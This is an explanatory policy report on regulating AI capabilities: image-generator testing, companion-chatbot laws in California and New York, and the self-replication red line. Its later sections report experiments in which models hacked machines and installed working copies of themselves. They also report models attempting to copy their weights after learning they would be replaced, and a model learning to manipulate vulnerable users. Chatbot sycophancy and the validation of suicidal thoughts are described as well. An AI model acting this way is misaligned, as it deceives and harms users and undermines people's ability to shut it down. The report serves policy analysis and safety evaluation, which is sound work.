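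### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Proving that a system produces child sexual abuse material normally requires generating some, which is a serious crime. An inspector therefore can't just enter a prompt and keep the result as evidence. Developers have the same problem when they check their own safeguards, and a company that tests thoroughly could be in more legal danger than one that doesn't test at all.

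The ban on such systems does not apply where a "without right" defence applies under national law. This defence protects people with a legitimate reason to handle the material, such as police officers investigating a crime. The preamble says that it includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, if the purpose is to check compliance with the ban. But the defence comes from each country's criminal law, so testers may be safe from prosecution in one member state but risk it in another for the same work.

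In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models without committing an offence. Authorisation would give these testers more certainty than a legal defence, which they might have to argue in court. But independent researchers without authorisation would still risk prosecution, and they often find problems that companies have missed.

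Testers without permission can test indirectly by checking whether a model can generate realistic nude adults and whether it can generate realistic children. A model that does both can probably combine them, though a filter might still stop it. Testers can also search the training data for known abuse images. These checks help show which models need attention, but they don't prove that a particular product breaks the law.

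Testing is much easier for images of adults. A company can photograph consenting volunteers and try to make its own system generate nude images of them. The volunteers' consent makes the pictures lawful, and their photographs test the filter just as rigorously as a stranger's would.

### Should the law ban only harmful uses?

Many people in the AI industry think lawmakers should punish harmful uses of AI rather than restrict its abilities. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued this in 2024, when he opposed an AI safety bill in California. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. In his view, only applications such as the bomb can be called safe or unsafe, not the motor technology itself, and a law that held motor makers responsible for bombs would mostly reduce the number of motors made.

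EDRi, which usually disagrees with the industry, makes a similar argument about image generators. It writes that "Liability should not attach simply because a general-purpose system can technically be jailbroken", and wants any ban to target abuse narrowly. But it also wants the EU to close the remaining gaps in the ban on emotion recognition, so it does not oppose banning systems in general.

Laws against sexual deepfakes, which ban uses of AI rather than capabilities, are already common. Bailie (2026) compared them for the Northern Ireland Assembly in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*. In England and Wales, it is a crime to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask somebody else to. South Korea allows up to seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching one. Australian federal law punishes sending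 them with up to six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made or altered the material. A court applying these laws can decide what the accused did without testing what a model can do.

The main objection is that such laws apply only after somebody has made or shared an image. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), an audit of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues argue that the EU's existing rules apply too late, depend on victims to find and report the images, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms although most of the material is on small sites, often offshore.

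Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Manipulated images were live for only eight of the 50, all women. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifier next to a politician's biography or portrait. Other results were only traces in a search index, some of which may never have led to an image. The gateway pages invite visitors to undress a named politician, but a use ban can't apply until a visitor does so.

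Ng's comparison is persuasive for a general model but weak for a nudifier, which is much closer to the bomb than to the motor. The EU's ban roughly follows this distinction. Targeting suppliers is also practical, because one app may serve thousands of users whom the police would otherwise have to find individually, and many victims never learn that a picture exists.

The EU's approach is less preventive than Virkkunen's statement suggests. Image generators don't need approval before release, so a regulator will often learn about a harmful one from a victim. But the ban lets the regulator act on the system itself, without having to identify who made each picture.

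British law applies at an earlier stage. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences covering nudification tools. As the title indicates, the law covers making such a tool as well as supplying it, so police could in principle act against a developer who has not yet released anything.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026, although fines have been possible since August 2025. The clearest sign of activity is in Denmark, where the agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in September that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing is a sensible place to start because call centres are an obvious market for voice-analysis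 software.

The deepfake ban is only a few days old, so nobody can judge it yet. The Commission has opened a complaint tool for systems that fall under the AI Office, and people can also complain to national authorities or go to court. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Companies must therefore comply for at least five weeks before final guidelines explain what counts as an adequate safeguard.

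The European Commission first acted against intermediaries. On 2 December, it asked Meta, Apple and Google to explain how they keep nudifiers from spreading through Meta's services, Google's search engine and the Apple and Google app stores. It made the request under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Acting through the app stores is probably a better way to reach the smaller apps than Article 5. An anonymous operator outside Europe can ignore a letter from a regulator, and the maximum fine for a small company may be less than the app earns in a few months. Apple and Google have European offices and much to lose, and an app that disappears from their stores loses many of its customers.

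Shultz and colleagues want to extend duties further along the same chain, to payment companies, web hosts and domain name registrars. They also want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. The owner of a gateway site might neither supply nor use a nudifier, in which case none of Article 5's three verbs applies.

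## Chatbots that must not be capable of harming children

The EU lets a company sell an image generator that can make illegal pictures, provided its safeguards are good enough. In 2025 California's legislature passed a stricter rule for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, partner or confidant. Under Assembly Bill 1064, a company could have offered a companion chatbot to a child only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October because he feared it would keep everyone under 18 from using these chatbots.

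The bill responded to several deaths. A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. Another lawsuit concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot.

### Six forbidden behaviours

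According to the final text in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1064*, a company could not have offered children a companion chatbot if it could foreseeably do one of six things:

1. encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating;
2. offering mental health therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or a suitable adult;
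3. encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity;
4. having erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child;
5. putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
6. optimising engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards against the first five.

A chatbot counted as a companion only if it remembered earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asked unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters.

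Legislators had already narrowed the bill considerably. An earlier draft would have barred developers from producing a companion chatbot for children if it could foreseeably cause "a harmful ongoing emotional attachment". The final version regulated only the companies that make chatbots available to users. Its findings still described emotional dependence as a harm, but dependence was no longer on the list of things a chatbot must not be capable of causing.

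### What a company would have had to show

The bill did not define "foreseeably capable". Any fluent chatbot is capable of all six behaviours if that means somebody could coax it into them. "Foreseeably" presumably excluded freak results, but the bill set no acceptable failure rate, specified no test and gave no defence to companies that had taken reasonable care.

On a strict reading, a company would have needed evidence that no conversation it should have expected could lead to any of the six. It would have had to work out what children talk to chatbots about, hold long conversations on those subjects while posing as children of different ages, and fix every failure. Even many successful tests would not have ruled out a failure in the next conversation. Once testers had found a failure, the company could hardly have called it unforeseeable, so thorough testing would also have given the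 other side evidence in court. The legislators' findings noted that safeguards weaken in long conversations, which would also have made it harder to claim that a failure was unforeseeable.

The text also allows a more lenient reading, under which a court might have asked only whether the behaviour was likely in ordinary use. Good test results would then have been a real defence.

Companies did not have to file anything or get approval before release, so a court would have considered the question only after someone sued. Enforcement would have meant arguing with large AI companies about what their products might do, and the state's Department of Justice asked for only one lawyer, one legal secretary and $100,000 for expert consultants, according to the analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025).

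### How a ban on a trait could exclude an age group

The prohibition protected only children, so a company could also have complied by keeping them off its chatbot. Until 2027, the company would have been liable only for users it actually knew to be children. After that, it would have had to reasonably determine that a user was not a child.

The penalties would have given companies a reason to exclude minors. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could have sued for punitive damages. A company would have violated the bill by making the chatbot available, but the bill did not specify how to count violations. If a court had counted each child separately, a company with 100,000 young users in California could have owed $2.5 billion for a chatbot that had misbehaved only once. A company that earned little from teenagers might well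 have decided to check users' ages and turn teenagers away.

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that developers of general-purpose models might be able to comply only by barring minors. Weight-loss tips can help one teenager and encourage another's eating disorder, and the model can't tell the two apart unless the user mentions the disorder. The coalition also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. Newsom accepted the general argument, writing that the bill's broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors, who needed to learn how to use AI safely.

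Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, replied that it targeted the most harmful characteristics of chatbots and "would have still allowed for educational tools for children", as Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a lobbying campaign.

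Bauer-Kahan's reply is stronger than it first appears, because the bill applied only to chatbots with all three companion features. A company could have complied without excluding children by giving them a version that forgot each session, or one that never asked about their feelings unprompted, since the six prohibitions would not have applied to either. The opponents were right, however, that the definition reached general-purpose chatbots, and the California Legislature's analysis confirms that it covered the version of ChatGPT that Raine used.

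Barring minors might still have been the cheapest way to comply with the bill. Character.AI announced a ban on under-18s in October 2025 after several lawsuits, although no such law required it to. A business that sells companionship has little else to offer children, while a company whose chatbot also helps with homework has more reason to build a restricted version. The bill would therefore probably have closed some services to minors and changed others.

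### Notices and procedures instead

Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 243, in the same month, according to a list of signed bills published on 13 October (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). SB 243 uses a capability only to decide which products it covers. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as those "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with several exemptions. It then imposes duties on the companies responsible for them.

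*SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, sets out the duties. A company must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must display a notice. It must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to AI and should take a break. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

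An investigator can check most of this, such as whether the reminder appeared after three hours, without deciding what the chatbot tends to do. But a chatbot could flatter a lonely child all evening, with a break reminder in the middle, and its operator would still comply.

### Abilities that every chatbot has

Parents worry about how readily a chatbot will flatter a child, encourage dependence or claim to be human when the child hasn't asked it to. That readiness is a propensity. Any good chatbot is able to do all three on request, and a novelist writing dialogue for a manipulative boyfriend needs it to, so a law against the ability would outlaw every competent language model.

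A developer can change such a tendency without removing the ability. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model four days after release because the chatbot had become too flattering. It had warmly congratulated one user who reported stopping medication and having a "spiritual awakening". The earlier version could presumably flatter people just as well on request, but it flattered them less often.

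Chatbots' habit of telling users what they want to hear, known as "sycophancy", comes partly from training. Developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A company may also have a commercial reason to leave this habit in place, since users tend to come back to a chatbot that agrees with them.

AB 1064 therefore used the word "capable" mostly to describe propensities, or how a chatbot tends to behave. This explains part of the disagreement over the veto. Opponents read "capable" nearly literally and concluded that no general model could meet the standard, while sponsors were thinking of how a well-designed product behaves.

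A model can also have too little of a propensity. The CCIA coalition asked whether a model should give a "coldly" accurate answer to a child who asks if a sick parent will die. Most people would want some tact, but the fifth item on AB 1064's list did not obviously allow a model to put comfort before accuracy.

### California and New York try again

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots, but they halted it after other child-safety groups objected to its content and to how they had gone about it. The legislature then passed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

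Adam's Law drops "foreseeably capable". From July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must take "reasonable measures to prevent" 14 kinds of behaviour, according to the text published by CalMatters Digital Democracy. They include:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child;
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support;
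- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often;
- excessive flattery.

One bad answer no longer makes the product illegal if the company took reasonable care. The EU's rule for general image generators works much the same way. Civil penalties are also lower, at up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

The law also restricts features, which are easier to check than tendencies. By default, a child can use a company's companion chatbots for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and push notifications are off. Memory of earlier conversations is also off by default, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings. The settings limit the conditions in which dependence seems likely to develop, though they don't prevent it.

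In New York, by contrast, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October 2026 that forbids a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for minors (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies the ban to features that produce the forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. It has no exception for unforeseeable outputs and no reasonable-care defence, which makes it stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per violation.

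It also covers more products. AB 1064 required three companion features, but New York's law covers any generative AI with a natural-language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". It exempts research and productivity tools only if they are unable to respond on other topics, or if a business uses them internally. Some ordinary educational uses therefore look doubtful:

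| What the chatbot does with a 14-year-old | Possible breach in New York |
|---|---|
| Answers questions in the voice of Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson | Suggesting that it is a real or fictional human character |
| Introduces itself as the pupil's maths tutor | Implying a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure |
| Writes "I think your second paragraph is stronger" | Presenting output as its personal opinion |
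| Recalls from last week that the pupil gets anxious before tests | Using information about the user's well-being from an earlier session |

A court might read these clauses more generously, and the state attorney general can issue rules that clarify them. But the table helps explain why the Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier draft. In a memo quoted by Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the council said the draft would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. CCIA called the definitions vague and subjective, and wanted the law to protect only children under 13 (Sepe, 2026, *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*).

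Companies can avoid the prohibition by checking ages, but the law accepts a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor. Adults who want the full product will have to prove their age another way. A company that doesn't want to check ages can give everyone the restricted version, and the rule for children would then change the product for adults too.

The GUARD Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban minors from using AI companions. This would be simpler to enforce than a list of prohibited behaviours, because a court would need to establish only whether the product was an AI companion and whether the user was a minor. The Act would deliberately impose the exclusion that Newsom feared AB 1064 would cause unintentionally.

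### Would two laboratories agree?

Suppose a 15-year-old shares an average school essay and the chatbot calls it brilliant. Legislators have described flattery in at least four ways, and each would need a different test.

| Text | What counts | Does the essay comment count? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Validation at the expense of accuracy or safety | Probably, if testers agree that the essay is average |
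| SB 1119, June 2026 draft | Validation that mainly serves engagement and is likely to impair the user's autonomy | Probably not on its own |
| SB 1119, as enacted | "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | It depends how much encouragement a 15-year-old should get |
| New York | "flattery or sycophancy", with no definition | Probably |

Researchers can measure sycophancy, but their results don't directly show whether a chatbot breaks the law. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) compared answers from 11 AI models with answers from people. The models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than people did, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In experiments, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people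 more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it.

This is good evidence that the tendency exists and matters. But the 49% depends on the comparison group. Strangers on the internet may be harsher than a kind teacher, and comparing the same chatbot with teachers would give a smaller number. Neither figure would establish how much flattery is "excessive".

A test's result can also depend on which users the laboratory simulates. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. In one example that California's legislative analysts cited, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his working week. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, a model could learn to pick them out and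 behave well with everybody else. One laboratory might therefore clear such a model after simulating typical users, while another that simulated troubled teenagers would reject it.

Two laboratories could also get different results if they test conversations of different lengths, because safeguards weaken over many turns. The results depend too on the company's instructions, which can make the same model a brisk tutor or an affectionate friend. The laboratories would probably agree about a chatbot that routinely tells children it is human, but to agree about flattery they would first have to choose the same users, conversation length, standard of comparison and cut-off, none of which these laws specify.

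Dependence is harder still, because it develops over weeks and a transcript may show little sign of it. China's internet regulator addressed this in draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would forbid providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing addiction. It would also require them to assess how dependent their users are becoming, intervene in cases of addiction, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. Investigators could look for evidence of a design goal in a company's internal documents, which is easier than measuring a tendency. But assessing dependence means monitoring users' emotions, which would somewhat reduce their privacy.

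### Enforcement

Neither of the 2026 state laws has been tested in court, because New York's doesn't take effect until January and California's main duties don't begin until July. Meanwhile, eight states sued OpenAI under older consumer protection statutes in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults, as Levy reports. Character.AI and Google have settled several lawsuits over chatbots that minors used, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Such cases depend on what happened to particular people, so a court can decide them without measuring a chatbot's general tendencies, but they come after the harm has occurred.

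California will rely partly on independent auditors, and the first audits of existing chatbots are due by 2029. The auditors must report whether a company has set up suitable policies and followed them, and describe the tests the company used to check its safeguards. They don't have to run a common test of their own, so two chatbots could pass on different evidence. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032, which probably leaves out many smaller businesses that specialise in companion chatbots.

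Both laws may also be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because they restrict what a chatbot can write. In May 2025, a judge in the Florida case rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the family's lawsuit proceed under product liability law, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule. The California committee's staff argue that the state can regulate text that no human chose to write. Their argument is reasonable, though they work for a committee chaired by Bauer-Kahan, who helped write the bill. The argument seems stronger for a requirement to keep a chatbot from encouraging suicide than for New York's ban on output framed as a personal opinion.

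## Self-replication as a red line

Unlike the chatbot laws in California and New York, which deal with a system's effects on its users, a ban on self-replication would be meant to protect people's ability to switch a system off. If an AI model could copy itself to other people's computers and keep running there, shutting down the original would achieve little, because somebody would have to find and disable every copy.

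Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether AI has already crossed the red line on self-replication, mainly because they were testing for different things. Self-replication still looks much easier to test for than flattery, since an experiment either produces a second working copy or does not.

### Three readings of one sentence

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China, the United States and other countries, published the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The statement sets out five "red lines", or limits that AI must never cross. The first is that an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers making exact copies and creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The other four concern power-seeking, help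 with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these.

Leaving self-improvement aside, the sentence could forbid three different things:

1. **Ability.** The system can copy itself when someone tells it to.
2. **Unprompted act.** The system copies itself although nobody asked.
3. **Sustained independence.** The copies keep running without human help, which means finding computers, paying for them or stealing them, and avoiding shutdown.

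The words "be able to" suggest the first reading, "approval" suggests the second, and "assistance" arguably suggests the third. The "and" is also a problem because, taken literally, it means that a model breaks the rule if it copies itself on its owner's orders but needs no help.

Approval also fits poorly in a rule about ability, because a model that can copy itself with permission can usually do so without it. Permission doesn't change the model's parameters. The rule must therefore either ban the skill outright or depend on safeguards around the model, such as limits on access to its own weights. An outright ban would be awkward because copying models is routine. Cloud services start extra copies when demand rises, and an engineer might reasonably ask an AI agent to set up a second server.

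### The Fudan experiment

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and two colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI could already replicate itself. OpenAI and Google had recently reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for their leading models. The Fudan team tested two weaker open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters.

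The researchers connected each model to software that let it operate a computer, told the model to replicate itself on that computer, and left it alone. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine, and neither model refused in any trial.

The team also reported successes in two harder scenarios. In one, the system instructed its copy to make another copy. In the other, it copied itself before a shutdown, but only because the researchers, simulating a malicious actor, had added code with that instruction.

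Ten trials per model are few, but enough to show the ability exists. They show little about the other two readings, because the researchers supplied the instruction, the computer and the model's own files. The paper's warning that such systems could "form an AI species" and collude against people goes far beyond what the experiment tested.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) repeated the claim the following March. It explained that other evaluators had reached a different result because they had tested the component skills, while this work tested the whole task.

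### RepliBench and its parts

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, chose the component approach. Its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 groups of tasks covering four stages: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, getting a copy to run on new computers, and keeping it running there. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

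The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 according to its factsheet, tracked progress on 11 of the groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping access to it. The institute concluded that models were unlikely to replicate themselves across the internet in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to do so spontaneously.

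A model can score well on each stage of self-replication and still be unlikely to complete all of them. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would pass all four only about 13% of the time. A model that can retry or work around a failed step would do better. Scores on individual stages therefore can't establish whether a system can replicate, but they do show which stage limits it.

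The report also defines self-replication as models copying themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", which is the second reading. RepliBench measures how well models perform tasks that testers assign, so a model could pass all of them and never copy itself unprompted.

### What models could do in 2026

Air and colleagues, who work with the research group Palisade, published an end-to-end test in May 2026 that was considerably harder than Fudan's. The model had to break into a second computer, install a complete AI model there and get it to answer questions. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments in all. These are some of the results against the first target:

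| Model | Runs it refused | Working copy in the remaining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 77 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 11 of 59 | 33% |

Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were released only nine months apart. If the refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to about 15%. Whether they should count depends, as with Fable 5, on whether a rule applies to the model's parameters or to the product.

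The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Strictly speaking, this was not self-replication. The Beijing statement covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, and Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker model from another company, is arguably neither.

In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next target. The run started from a single prompt and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy could have continued.

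This is much closer to sustained independence than the Fudan experiment, but the researchers made the task easier by giving every target a single simple flaw and no further defences, and by providing machines powerful enough to run the model. Experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI acting alone than about criminals using such agents to automate known attack methods.

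Anthropic added a warning on 12 October. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves in such devices, and quotes the company as saying that "a replicator like this would be challenging to shut down". The devices include smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, according to the Utah news site KSL.

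The tests behind the warning were simplified, with some security steps removed. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models completed the whole process, but models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish it. Whether models that small can replicate evidently depends on the test, since Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, had finished Palisade's test in a third of the runs it didn't refuse.

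### Has AI crossed the line?

On the first reading, AI had crossed the self-replication red line by December 2024. Any dispute now is about how difficult the conditions must be for self-replication to count.

The second reading depends on what counts as unprompted. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure, and another in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. Nobody told the models to copy themselves, but the researchers built situations that gave them a reason to. The AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts, probably because it used a stricter idea of spontaneity. Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a test environment in 2026, but Air and colleagues note that it did not copy itself.

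Nobody has shown the third, which would take a copy that finds its own computers in the real world and keeps them while people try to remove it. Experts surveyed for a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation gave a median date of 2027 for AI able to replicate and spread on the internet, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign.

Legislators could ban the ability to self-replicate, or they could ban systems that can survive independently. The first ban would be the easiest to test for, but it would cover Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which anyone can already download. The second would address the real danger, but the most convincing test would be to release such a system and see whether anyone could stop it. Regulators have a similar problem with chimeras that might have human-like minds.

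### The Global Call

The campaign launched on 22 September 2025, ahead of that year's UN General Assembly, with the support of more than 200 prominent individuals and 50 organisations. By mid-2026, more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations had signed. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international chemical weapons watchdog. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, also signed, as did Z.ai, whose model later completed Anthropic's replication test.

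The call demands red lines without endorsing any in particular, which presumably helped it attract such a range of people. Its website divides its examples into lines on uses, which restrict people, and lines on behaviours, which restrict the systems. The first group includes a ban on delegating the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI, and the second includes a ban on self-replication. The suggested rule would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It drops the Beijing statement's requirement of human assistance, which removes one oddity, but it still describes systems as capable of something without permission. A separate example, which would prohibit systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing control of them, is closer to the third reading and to what people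 actually fear.

The campaign defines behaviour inconsistently. Its website explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which means capabilities. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay supporting the call, describes them as actions that a system must never take, even if a user orders it to. A model that could copy itself but always refused to would cross the red line under the website's definition but not under the essay's.

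In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the call, and eight colleagues proposed three criteria for a workable red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply in the same way everywhere. They admitted that some popular candidates meet these criteria poorly. For example, whether advice on weapons of mass destruction is effective depends on what the person asking already knows.

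The essay describes self-replication as easier to define than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. This is true of the act, but the ability to self-replicate is harder to call obviously unacceptable, since a useful agent may need it to manage servers. Russell and his colleagues avoid this problem by prohibiting the act, writing that systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". Someone would still have to decide whether an agent with general orders to keep a website running is acting autonomously when it starts a second copy of itself.

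### Proving that it won't happen

Under both the Beijing statement and the campaign's proposal, developers would have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross the red lines. IDAIS mentions rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as possible evidence. Laboratories that want a weakened select agent excluded from the select agent rules also bear the burden of proof, but they have a fair idea of what will satisfy officials.

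The essay argues that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove compliance, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough and people keep finding new jailbreaks. It adds that a better analysis would probably show the models breaking the rules. It proposes that developers start again with designs that allow such proof. It compares this to nuclear power, where operators must show an extremely low risk of failure before they may switch on a plant, whether or not they know how to build one that safe.

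This position is reasonable for anyone who thinks the alternative is a substantial risk of extinction. But it turns a ban on one trait into a ban on nearly every leading model, at least until someone invents a kind of model without that trait, so governments would have to defend it as a whole-system ban.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The call was for governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines that were already "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then. The campaign's website set out a more modest plan. States might endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February, and more might be defined at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them.

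By early December no international agreement on self-replication had appeared. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. The summit's declaration was mostly a call for investment in AI capacity in the Global South. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His remarks imply that neither existed yet.

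Other UN officials explicitly call for red lines. Volker Türk, the human rights chief, argued for them before the Human Rights Council in September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. He also wanted independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026), which describes countries competing to shape the global rules.

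Agreements between governments mostly concern uses of AI, a pattern also seen in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance with AI. Governments came closest to an agreement on capabilities at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify risk thresholds that advanced AI should not cross without effective mitigation, though they did not set any at the summit.

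The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* gives some reasons for the slow progress. The Future Society, which helps run the campaign, gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025. Participants thought a universal red line on losing control of AI would require the United States and China to coordinate, which was difficult while they were competing. They also expected governments and companies to invoke national security and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

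### Does a crossed line still count?

If the Fudan researchers were right, AI had crossed this red line nine months before the campaign began, and no government treated it as an emergency. Critics of red lines can reasonably conclude that a limit loses its force when developers pass it without consequences, and that the next limit will look negotiable too.

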